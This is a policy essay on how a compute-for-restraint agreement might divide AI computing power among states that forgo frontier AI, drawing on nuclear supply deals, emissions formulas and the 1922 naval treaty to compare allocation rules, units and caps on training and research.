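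The UAE made a very definite promise and received permission to trade in return. Kerr and Nikitin point out that a 123 agreement authorizes cooperation but does not guarantee it. The UAE's agreement did not entitle it to a specific number of reactors or tons of fuel, so the bargain was closer to Belfield's right to import chips than to a compute allocation. It worked out well for the UAE, which bought four reactors from a South Korean consortium and had all of them running by 2024.

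American officials called these terms the "gold standard" and hoped that other countries would accept them. Taiwan accepted the same ban in 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*, although Kerr and Nikitin describe the Emirati provisions as found in no other American agreement. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, also counts Taiwan, and finds that only these two of the 26 agreements in place meet the standard. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so fuel was hardly its only reason to accept. Vietnam made only a political commitment in 2014, stating in the preamble to its agreement that it intends to rely on the international market for fuel.

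All the agreements contain a weaker condition, which requires a partner to get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material that the United States supplied or that the partner produced with American equipment. States routinely accept this condition, but they nearly always refuse a ban that also covers their own uranium and machines. A compute agreement would face the same difficulty, because a promise to forgo frontier AI has to cover every chip in the country, not just those in the allocation. Judging by the nuclear record, a supplier should find it easy to attach rules to the chips it provides and hard to extend them to the rest.

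The two governments that accepted the ban may also have given up very little. The UAE had no enrichment plant to close, and Menton notes that most states have concluded that it is cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to produce it. Frontier AI might be worth far more to a state than its own enrichment would be. If so, the UAE's acceptance is weak evidence of what states would want in return for forgoing frontier AI.

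The United States has been retreating from the standard for years. In 2004, President Bush asked the main nuclear suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that didn't already have it, but they could not agree (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The Obama administration tried to get the same result one agreement at a time, then announced in 2013 that it would not insist on the ban everywhere. In November 2025, President Trump dropped US opposition to enrichment in South Korea.

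Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade and got better terms than its neighbor. Its agreement, which went to Congress in August 2026, requires neither a ban on enrichment nor the Additional Protocol. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), it provides for a two-year joint study, after which the two governments could agree to enrichment in the kingdom up to 5%, and up to 20% after a further study. The Saudi crown prince said publicly in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did, a threat that may not have helped him but did not disqualify his country from an agreement.

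The UAE's agreement allows it to seek a revision if the United States gives a neighbor more permissive terms, so the Saudi deal could undo the best example of a state trading enrichment for supply. Early signers of a compute agreement would probably want a similar clause, in case a neighbor that held out longer got more chips for a smaller commitment. But the clause would make later concessions harder for the supplier to make, because it might have to extend them to every state that had already signed.

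### Does civilian help make weapons more likely?

Suppliers also worry that the reward itself will help the recipient do what it promised not to do. Two studies of nuclear technology reach opposite conclusions on whether this happens.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000. His statistical analysis found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programs and to build a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. He supports this with short histories of India and South Africa. Even help that most people regard as innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

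Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, used statistics and case histories covering 1954 to 2000 to compare countries with and without nuclear energy programs. He found that countries with programs were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that an energy program gives a state more of the skills needed to build weapons, but he argues that two political effects counteract this. Foreign governments watch a country with an energy program more closely, so they are more likely to notice a secret weapons program, and the country has more to lose from sanctions because its power stations depend on foreign suppliers.

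They disagree partly because they counted different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include help that never led to a power station. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Supplying the reactor counts as cooperation in Fuhrmann's sense, but the reactor isn't a nuclear energy program in the usual sense. A state already interested in nuclear weapons also has a reason to sign cooperation agreements, so the agreements may partly reflect that interest rather than cause it. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

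"More likely" and "rarely" are also compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 countries without help starts a weapons program and 3 in 100 countries with help do. Help then triples the risk, yet 97% of recipients never start a program. This reconciles the two titles better than it reconciles the two results, because Miller finds no significant increase.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010), in the journal that had published his work. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig had studied a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, such as help with bomb design or with plants that produce weapons material. He found that states that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

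None of this work tests a bargain in which the recipient renounces something, so it applies to compute only by analogy. A supplier can still try to build Miller's two effects into an agreement. They depend on outsiders being able to see what the recipient is doing and on the recipient continuing to need those outsiders. Reserved capacity in a foreign data center meets both conditions. A one-time shipment of chips, with training for local engineers and no inspectors, looks much more like the help that worried Fuhrmann.

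### Where compute differs from uranium

The two bargains are politically similar because in both, a few suppliers ask for a lasting promise, and the recipient has to wonder whether they will still deliver after a dispute. The physical differences are large, and some favor compute.

The uranium stock that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 can make as much fuel today as it could then, but a bank of AI chips filled that year would now be outdated. Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2019, the V100, performs about an eighth as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100. An international compute reserve would therefore have to keep replacing its hardware, and donors would have to keep paying for it.

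A state that is guaranteed computing power can't protect itself by stockpiling chips because, as Belfield pointed out, they go out of date too quickly. A supplier of compute therefore keeps its leverage for longer than a supplier of reactor fuel, which can be stockpiled. In May 2025, Iran had 45.5 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium in fuel assemblies for its Tehran research reactor, which uses 5 to 7 kilograms a year. The Arms Control Association thinks Iran may have kept this seven- or eight-year supply partly because it had had trouble getting fuel before, though US envoy Steve Witkoff took the stockpile as evidence of a plot.

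The more serious difference is that reactor fuel is separate from the equipment used to make bomb material. A state that receives uranium enriched to under 5% can't make a bomb from it without an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so a supplier can provide the fuel and withhold the plants. Compute can't be divided this way, since the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Giving a state a large compute allocation is more like giving it a working centrifuge plant on the condition that it doesn't enrich uranium beyond 5%.

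The United States has never transferred a uranium enrichment plant to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The plant reportedly under discussion for Saudi Arabia would be a "black box" that Americans would build and run, with Saudi staff kept away from the centrifuges. The association still worries that Saudi Arabia could seize it. Access to a finished AI model would be more like a supply of fuel than access to compute would be, which may be why Ho and colleagues wrote so much about sharing models and so little about sharing compute. However, comparing compute to an enrichment plant overstates the risk of small allocations, since a few hundred chips would not get a state far toward a frontier model.

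Remote use of computing power partly makes up for this. A country needs its reactors at home or close by, so the supplier has to hand over the fuel. If the United States used its right to demand fuel back from the UAE, it would have to collect radioactive material from an unwilling government. A supplier that keeps the chips in its own data center has nothing to collect. But Eurodif similarly kept its uranium in France, which benefited France, and Iran has complained about the arrangement ever since.

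Remote use also makes the promise harder to write. The Emirati pledge covers facilities and activities "within its territory", which is adequate for enrichment because few countries would host another state's centrifuges. But a state that promised only not to train frontier AI within its territory could train it on chips rented abroad without breaking its promise. The promise would have to cover computing time that the state's agencies and companies bought anywhere, and cloud companies in other countries would have to help enforce it.

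Another advantage of fuel is that engineers can calculate how much is enough, whether for the Tehran reactor, which needs 5 to 7 kilograms a year, or for any power station. A promise to keep a country's reactors running is therefore fairly precise even if it doesn't specify a tonnage. Nobody can calculate how much compute a country of ten million people needs, and its government will probably want more each year.

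## How large should each state's share be?

Without a way to calculate need, an agreement would have to divide compute by a rule that enough governments accept. Governments would have to agree on the total for all the states that forgo frontier AI, and then on each state's share. No share could be large enough to let a state train a frontier model quickly, but governments could still disagree widely about how large shares should be below that limit. The existing proposals contain no formula, but governments have used formulas to divide other things, including greenhouse gas emissions and battleships.

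### Five candidate rules

Let *S* be the size of the pool in H100-equivalents. Except for the world stock, the totals in the table cover only the states that share the pool.

| Rule | A state's allocation | Who gains | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | *S* × its population / total population | Populous, poorer states | Everyone has the same claim to AI's benefits |
| Proportional to GDP | *S* × its GDP / total GDP | Rich states | A bigger economy gives up more by forgoing frontier AI |
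| Proportional to present holdings | *S* × its compute / total compute | States that have already bought chips | Services that already run on AI can continue |
| Measured need | Its need *N*, or *S* × *N* / total need if the pool is too small | States with many internet users and ambitious public services | Chips go where people will use them |
| Fixed percentage of the world stock | *f* × *W*, where *W* is the world stock and *f* the agreed percentage | States that can't keep up with the world's growth alone | A state keeps its relative position |

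A fixed percentage determines how an allocation grows, but the states still have to agree on the percentage, *f*. They could take it from one of the other four rules or bargain over it. LUMI's partner countries divide their half of the machine according to what each paid, but states that forgo frontier AI would contribute a promise instead of money, and there is no agreed way to value that promise.

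Shares could be set by population or by GDP. Population is easy to check, and the computing power needed to run models grows with the number of users. GDP is a better guide to what a state gives up, because it limits what the government could have spent on a frontier program. The choice makes a large difference to some countries. India has about 18% of the world's people and less than 4% of its GDP, so its share of a worldwide pool would be about five times as large by population as by GDP.

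Present holdings are hard to measure because most chips belong to companies that operate in several countries. If an American company owns chips in Frankfurt and rents them to a French bank, the United States, Germany and France could all claim them. Basing shares on present holdings would also be rather perverse, since it would guarantee the most compute to the states that least need a guarantee.

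Measuring need would require governments to list the services they planned to run, and each would have a reason to exaggerate. If inspectors measured actual use instead, a ministry could raise next year's allocation by running pointless jobs this year, and a country that started with no chips would appear to need none.

The reasons Dennis and colleagues give for sharing AI's benefits lead to different rules for dividing computing power. A supplier that wants growth in poor countries would divide the pool by population or need, perhaps only among low- and middle-income countries, which Dennis and colleagues define as those with a national income per person of $14,005 or less in 2023. If the aim is to let countries shape their own AI, every state should get a minimum amount, because training a given model takes as much compute in a small country as in a large one. A supplier that wants states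 to forgo frontier AI would offer most to those most able to build it. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the UAE as places where companies were already trying to build it in January 2025.

The shares are mainly meant to persuade states not to build frontier AI. An equal share per person may be the fairest rule, but it could give a great deal of computing power to states that were never going to build frontier AI and too little to dissuade the few that might.

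### An illustrative pool for three states

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the world stock is 20 million H100-equivalents and three forgoing states share 5% of it, or 1 million. State A has 200 million people, half of them online, a GDP of $1 trillion, and 20,000 H100-equivalents already. State B has 40 million people, 90% of them online, a GDP of $1 trillion, and 100,000 H100-equivalents already. State C has 10 million people, all of them online, a GDP of $0.5 trillion, and 80,000 H100-equivalents already.

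| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 800,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| GDP | 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Present holdings | 100,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Need, at 2025 levels of chatbot use | 100,000 | 36,000 | 10,000 |
| Need, at ten times that use | 685,000 | 247,000 | 68,000 |
| 50,000 each, then the rest by population | 730,000 | 186,000 | 84,000 |

The table's rows for need are based on OpenAI's compute use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Roughly half went to research and training, and the other half served about a billion users. The half that served users works out to about one H100-equivalent per 1,150 users, which the table rounds to 1,000. At that rate, the three states together would need only 146,000, about a seventh of the pool. But people who hand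 whole tasks to AI agents use far more compute than people who ask a chatbot a few questions. If use per person were ten times higher, the states would need 1.46 million, and each would get about 68% of its need.

The pool is generous by the standards of 2025. It is also about as large as the compute that a single developer, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had at the end of that year, according to the same estimates.

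A and B have economies of the same size and could pay for the same frontier program. Under the GDP rule they get the same amount for giving it up, while under the population rule A gets five times as much as B. A's negotiators could object to equal amounts because A has five times as many patients and schoolchildren to serve. The GDP rule would give C 20 H100-equivalents per thousand people and A only two.

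B and C both do best under present holdings. If the three states voted, that rule would win two to one, with the state that has 80% of the people voting against it.

C has little reason to accept the population rule. It already has 80,000 H100-equivalents, so a floor of 40,000 would at most serve as insurance. If the agreement set a quota instead, C would have to give up half of what it has. The GDP rule would offer C some inducement, since it would have 120,000 more than it has now. A supplier that particularly wanted C's promise would have to use a rule other than the population rule, or offer C something other than compute.

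States could disagree even about how to measure GDP, because goods and services are usually cheaper in poorer countries. Economists can correct for this by valuing every economy at the same prices. If the correction raised A's GDP to $3 trillion and B's to $1.5 trillion but left C's unchanged, the shares would become 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000, halving C's allocation.

### Present use or equal shares?

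Governments have had a similar argument about greenhouse gases since the early 1990s. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most rich countries accepted targets based on their own 1990 emissions, such as 8% below that level for the European Union and 6% below for Japan. A country that had polluted heavily could therefore keep polluting more than others. The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain had argued in 1991 that every person has an equal claim to the atmosphere, which would have given India a far larger share than one based on its actual emissions.

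The case for present use was mostly practical. A country can't replace all its power stations in a year, and a heavy emitter could refuse to sign a treaty that ignored this. State C is in the same position if its hospitals already run on its 80,000 H100-equivalents.

One compromise, "contraction and convergence", came from the Global Commons Institute in London. The world would shrink its total emissions while national shares moved gradually from present use to equal amounts per person. If the change takes *T* years, then after *t* years

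state's share = (1 − *t*/*T*) × share by present use + (*t*/*T*) × share by population

Halfway through, a pool of 1 million would give A 450,000, B 330,000 and C 220,000.

This compromise should be easier for compute than it was for emissions, because the total is growing. C's share would fall from 40% of the pool to 4%. But if the pool grew 3.3-fold a year and the change took three years, C's allocation would still rise from 400,000 to about 1.4 million, and nobody would have to switch anything off. If the pool grew slowly, C would lose compute and would probably resist.

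The base year also caused trouble. Russia's Kyoto target was its 1990 emissions level, but Soviet industry then collapsed, leaving Russia with a large surplus of emission rights it had done nothing to earn. A single year makes more difference in AI. A base date of December 2025 would exclude every chip the UAE has imported under its 2025 agreement with the United States, because the first batch arrived in May 2026. But if negotiators announced a future base date, every government that could afford chips would rush to buy them before that date.

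The moral argument for equal shares per person is weaker for compute than for the atmosphere, because companies designed, built and paid for the chips, while nobody made the atmosphere. A forgoing state's claim to compute depends more on what it has agreed to give up than on a right that everyone is born with. But the state gives up frontier AI on behalf of all its citizens, so population has some relevance.

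Countries never agreed on a formula for dividing up cuts in emissions, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each chooses its own target. Negotiators could similarly agree on a separate amount of computing power with each state, though every government would then compare its offer with its neighbor's.

### What should the number count?

C's 40,000 H100-equivalents would look quite different in other units.

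| Unit | C's allocation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 if they are all H100s | Old and new chips count the same |
| Chip-hours | 350 million a year | The total doesn't show when the chips are available |
| FLOP | About 1.3 × 10^27 a year in 16-bit format, at full speed | It ignores memory and the connections between chips |
| Percentage | 0.2% of the world stock | Someone has to measure the world stock |

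A promise of 40,000 chips is the easiest kind to inspect but also the easiest to cheat on. The supplier could send 40,000 of Nvidia's old V100s, which would equal about 5,000 H100s. If it instead sent Google's latest TPU in the database described by Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, C would have the equivalent of 92,000 H100s. China's share of the world's compute likewise depends on whether one counts chips or measures their total speed.

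Chip-hours have the same weakness unless the agreement specifies the chip. A FLOP budget doesn't depend on the type of chip but does depend on the precision of the arithmetic, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations in 8-bit format as in 16-bit. The agreement would have to limit how much of an annual FLOP budget a state could save up, as it would with unused chip-hours.

H100-equivalents solve the warehouse problem but have other flaws. They are based on manufacturers' published speeds, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. The world's capacity to run AI agents has also grown faster than its raw compute, and the figures given earlier imply that the average H100-equivalent became about 77% better at running them in a year. A state still using its old chips would have missed that improvement, even though its official allocation was the same. A measure of inference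 capacity, like the one in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), would be a better unit for a state that mainly runs finished models, if the parties could agree on one.

A percentage avoids many of these problems, but the agreement would have to say whether it applies to all chips sold or only those running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them would have been running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. C's 0.2% could therefore mean 40,000, 32,000 or 24,000 H100-equivalents. Companies would also have to disclose more than they do now.

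### How a fixed share shrinks

An allocation that looks reasonable at the signing can become tiny within a few years. If the world stock starts at *W* and multiplies by *g* each year, a fixed amount *a* is worth

share after *t* years = *a* / (*W* × *g*^*t*)

C's 40,000 is 0.2% of the stock of 20 million. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports 3.3-fold yearly growth. At that rate, the stock would reach 719 million in three years, and C's 40,000 would be about 0.006% of it.

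Growth may well be slower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If that continues, growth in the total stock will gradually slow to a similar rate. Europe 2031 forecasts that bottlenecks in chipmaking will slow growth from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. Its forecast is in gigawatts, however, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

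| Yearly growth of the world stock | Stock after three years | C's share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 719 million | 0.006% |
| 2.5-fold | 313 million | 0.013% |
| 2.2-fold | 213 million | 0.019% |
| 1.25-fold | 39 million | 0.10% |

C loses about half its relative position even in the slowest case.

The example's figure of 20 million is already out of date. According to Epoch AI data reported by Liang (2026), more than 60 very large data centers represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, as of July 2026. That implies a total of about 44 million, although the 60 include sites still under construction. In May, Epoch AI also expected the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million by the end of the year. A 5% pool would then be 3 million H100-equivalents.

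Whether dilution matters depends on what the compute is for. C's hospitals can treat as many patients with 40,000 H100-equivalents in year three as in year one, and better methods should let them treat more. But C's scientists, companies and army compete with foreign rivals that have 36 times as much compute as before. A government that cared about any of these would want a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

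Keeping C at 0.2% of the world's compute would take 1.4 million H100-equivalents after three years. That is more than the whole pool at the start, and it amounts to 144 for every thousand people in C. The suppliers would still set aside 5% of the world's compute each year, so their proportional burden would not grow, but C's allocation could eventually become large enough for breakout. An agreement might instead double the allocation each year, up to a fixed limit. C would then have 320,000 H100-equivalents after three years, and both sides could plan for that number without agreeing on the size of the world stock.

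### The fleet ratios of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they and two other powers agreed on national shares. The treaty's text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits each country's capital ships, mainly battleships and battlecruisers, to the following total tonnage once replacement was complete:

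| Power | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

These limits were ceilings, so the treaty did not guarantee any state a fleet. The ratios for the three largest navies roughly matched the sizes of their existing fleets. The ships that the treaty let each keep at first totaled about 501,000 tons for the United States, 580,000 for Britain and 301,000 for Japan.

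Japan instead based its claim on need. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the Japanese had calculated that they needed 70% of the strength of either larger navy to win a war in the western Pacific. The treaty gave them 60%. The difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed, helped hold up the conference for months. Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including the American Philippines and British Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore.

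The deal was arguably good for Japan. Its chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also make the American fleet smaller and less threatening, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. American industry could have outbuilt Japan's by much more than five to three. But many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. They thought it left Japan unable to defend itself, and it formally ranked Japan, a victor of the First World War, below Britain and the United States.

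A public list of compute shares could cause the same resentment, even if every state on it gained. Setting the shares by formula might help, because a government can more easily explain a small share that follows from its country's population than one that foreign diplomats chose for it. The share would also change as the population did, unlike the naval ratios, which stayed the same unless all five powers agreed to change them.

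The choice of unit caused arguments in 1922 too. The Washington Naval Treaty had to define a ton and specify that a ship's weight included ammunition and drinking water but not fuel. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no limit on their total tonnage, so the navies competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. Similarly, a compute agreement that counted only arithmetic speed would encourage states to buy chips with as much memory as possible.

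Another treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps), was signed in London in 1930. It extended the halt in battleship building to 1936 and also limited cruisers. Japan again wanted 70% and again had to compromise, which caused a political crisis at home. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November, and he died of his wounds the next year.

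In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. It then demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and when they refused, it left the next naval conference in January 1936. The treaty's limits expired at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had permitted.

The treaty restrained the largest navies for nearly 15 years, but battleships changed slowly. The five powers planned to review technical developments after eight years and to replace most ships after twenty. The world's AI compute would grow about sixfold in eight years even if it grew only 1.25-fold a year, so a compute agreement would need to revise its numbers much more often.

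Japan's notice of withdrawal ended the Washington treaty for all five powers, because its terms allowed any one country to end it by withdrawing. If a compute agreement had a similar clause, every forgoing state would lose its allocation as soon as one of them left. Cutting off only the state that leaves would be fairer. Its neighbors might then want to give up their own allocations and start frontier programs, and the agreement would have to specify whether they could.

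## How would national shares work under a limit on AI training?

The Washington Naval Treaty limited both the weight of each battleship and the total weight of each fleet. Proposals to slow down AI differ in what they limit. Some cap the size of a single training run, others cap the chips that a state or data center may hold, and several from 2026 cap the fraction of a company's compute that goes to AI research.

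These caps would affect a compute allocation in different ways. State C in the earlier example has an allocation of 40,000 H100-equivalents. A cap on training runs would let C have all its chips but limit how long it could use them together to train one model. A cap on holdings would have to be at least 40,000 H100-equivalents, because a lower cap would prevent C from holding its guaranteed share. A cap on research would let C run finished models on every chip and restrict only its work on improving them.

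### Limits on a single training run

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban any AI system whose development takes more than 10^24 FLOP. States would also have to regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP, for example by requiring outside audits. The draft doesn't limit how many chips a state may own, though states would have to report where their large concentrations of chips are. Its only provision on benefits is a promise to work toward distributing them globally, which doesn't mention compute.

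Scher and colleagues suggest the same limit, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

A training run at a limit of this size would use very little of C's allocation. At half their 16-bit speed, all 40,000 of its chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. C could train many small models in a year, but it would probably use most of its chips to run models, because no permitted training run could keep them busy for long. Even a single H100 would reach Miotti's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP in 23 days, so a university project on one chip could fall under national regulation.

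The two drafts also differ on which models C could run. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development, which would rule out many of the best models with published weights, so the same allocation would be worth much less under his treaty.

Miotti's draft also defines FLOP too narrowly, as 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train large models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so the ban, read literally, would miss most of the training it is meant to stop.

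### Limits on chips

Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies only to clusters outside monitored facilities, so C could hold its whole allocation as long as inspectors could watch it. The 16-chip limit fits their training limits fairly well. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, though only two weeks to reach 10^22.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would start by declaring their compute and pausing all new training runs, though existing models could keep running. Companies would later train under a common compute ceiling.

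Plan A also includes something close to a national share. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 blog post about the plan, says middle powers would receive a share of compute as a condition of joining, but doesn't give an amount. However, these states would not be forgoing frontier AI. The plan predicts that in 2035 there will be about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

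A state that gave up frontier AI would be in a weak position under Plan A. The plan would require companies to publish their research but ban them from publishing the weights of new models after 2030. The state could read how to build the latest model but could not build or download it. It would have to run older models on its allocation of computing power or pay for access to someone else's newer model.

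Plan A also sets worldwide limits on inference, which depend on how much of the activity is recorded. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, gives them as 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer inference with no records, 100 million with a random portion recorded, and 100 billion with full records. A co-author of Plan A replied to the critique without disputing these figures, and added that the plan would still work if a much larger fraction went unrecorded.

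The world had only about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the lowest limit would matter immediately, while the two higher ones would matter only once the world had much more computing power. If governments divided the lowest limit among countries by population, C would get about 120 H100-equivalents for unrecorded use, enough for roughly 120,000 of its 10 million people at 2025 levels of chatbot use.

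### Limits on research

Dean and Larsen want companies to move compute away from making AI more capable. In their example, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for safety research and misuse filters each rise from 4% to 11%, and the remaining 7% is idle.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimums instead. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for running models for outside users and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. As a stopgap, a government could require companies to use all their compute for running models for outside users.

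These rules would need changes to apply to a state. A health ministry has no reason to spend a quarter of its chips on AI safety research, and it might need more than 5% of them to adapt models to its patients' records. For a state that forgoes frontier AI, the agreement could drop the safety minimum and replace the research percentage with a list of permitted kinds of training.

| Proposal | Main numerical limits | What they would mean for C's 40,000 |
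|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | No use of models above the ban, even ones that already exist |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22, 16 H100-equivalents per unmonitored site | Approval for any run that uses all the chips for more than eight minutes |
| Plan A | Worldwide inference: 100,000 without records, 100 million with some, 100 billion with full records | About 120 without records, if divided by population |
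| Dean and Larsen | 20% for capabilities research in the example | At most 8,000 for such research |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 70% for outside users and 25% for open safety research | At most 2,000 for anything else |

If a cap on capabilities research is set as a percentage of a company's compute, the amount allowed grows as the company adds chips. Suppose the cap is 20% and the company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold in a year, as the world's has. Twenty percent of the new stock equals 66% of the old one, so after a year the company would be using as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the cap. Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) by about a year.

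### Where would the compute come from?

If an agreement froze the world's stock of chips, giving some states more would leave others with fewer. Suppose the stock stayed at 20 million H100-equivalents and members still promised States A, B and C the 1 million in the earlier example. The three already have 200,000, so everyone else would have to give up 800,000, or about 4% of what they hold.

Few owners would hand over working chips, but an agreement could redirect replacements. If chips last five years, factories would have to make 4 million replacements a year. Sending 160,000 of those to the three states each year would give them their full share after five years, without switching off anyone's existing machines. Because the states would receive the chips gradually, they would presumably want to phase in their own promises at the same rate.

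In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, one contributor to the plan favors heavy restrictions on the chip supply and thinks they could gain 15 to 30 years by themselves in many scenarios. Such restrictions would make chips scarcer, which would make allocations more attractive to governments but harder to supply.

A ban on large training runs would free up many of developers' existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. Most of that half would need a new use if OpenAI could no longer train frontier models. But other developers would have spare chips at the same time, and rents would probably fall. A state could then rent compute cheaply without promising to forgo frontier AI, so the surplus that made a guaranteed share easier to provide would also make it a weaker inducement.

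A cap on research would have a similar but smaller effect. In Dean and Larsen's example, it frees 46% of the company's compute, with 32 percentage points going to customers and 14 to safety research and misuse filters. IFP, an American think tank, similarly suggests moving resources toward inference and new applications of AI if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Neither proposes reserving any of the freed compute for other states.

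A government could still combine the two ideas by capping the share of compute used for research and reserving part of the freed capacity for states that forgo frontier AI. Cutting OpenAI's research from half of its compute to 20% would have freed about 510,000 H100-equivalents. A tenth of that would more than cover C's allocation.

Someone would still have to pay for the computing power. At the invented rent of $2 an hour used earlier, 51,000 H100s would bring in about $890 million a year from ordinary customers. If the government took the chips without payment, the company would bear the cost of the state's promise as well as that of its own research cap. It might respond by buying fewer chips or building them abroad.

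The freed compute may also be temporary. Dean and Larsen want to use the year they hope to gain to negotiate a more durable policy, and a company would want its chips back if the cap ended. A state that had permanently promised to forgo frontier AI would need a contract that outlasted the cap and required the supplier to find the compute elsewhere.

### When running a model helps to train one

An allocation limited to inference can still be used for AI research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behavior more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came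 from reinforcement learning.

C could therefore generate millions of attempts on its inference-only chips and sell them to a foreign developer, which would train its own model on them. C could also run AI agents that write training code. Kimpson's monitor can detect training from a chip's electric current, but it can't detect what someone later does with a model's answers.

One remedy is to count such work toward the research cap, as Dean and Larsen do. To check this, auditors would have to follow the output after it left the data center, which is hard within one company and harder when a ministry can send its files to any country.

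An agreement could also restrict which models companies use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would barely affect a forgoing state, which would often be running older models anyway. For the same reason, it would do little to stop that state from helping a foreign developer.

Inspectors could instead check the uses directly. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that records a data center's network traffic and lets inspectors examine random samples. This could help show that the site runs only approved models and does not use them for prohibited purposes. However, the samples may expose private information, such as patients' records or a government's plans. Inspectors would also have to judge borderline cases, such as a hospital programmer asking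 a model to speed up machine-learning code.

A cruder safeguard in Plan A is to make publicly released models bad at AI research. A state that ran only these models could give a foreign laboratory little help. But programming and statistics are central to AI research, so the models might also be worse at tasks a tax office or a hospital needs.

### Pooling, lending and selling

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to share the first, general stage of training. They count more than €20 billion of existing and planned European facilities as capacity these states could use at frontier scale. States with guaranteed shares could pool their allocations in a similar way. Twenty-five states with 40,000 H100-equivalents each would together have 1 million, about as many as Meta Superintelligence Labs had at the end of 2025.

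A cap on each state's holdings would not prevent 25 states from pooling their chips for one large training run, because each state would be within its limit. A cap on training runs would prevent this, at least on paper, because it applies no matter how many governments supply the chips. An agreement that relied on national caps would therefore also need a rule that counts a joint project's chips as if one state owned them. But many harmless joint projects, such as a regional weather model, would then need special permission.

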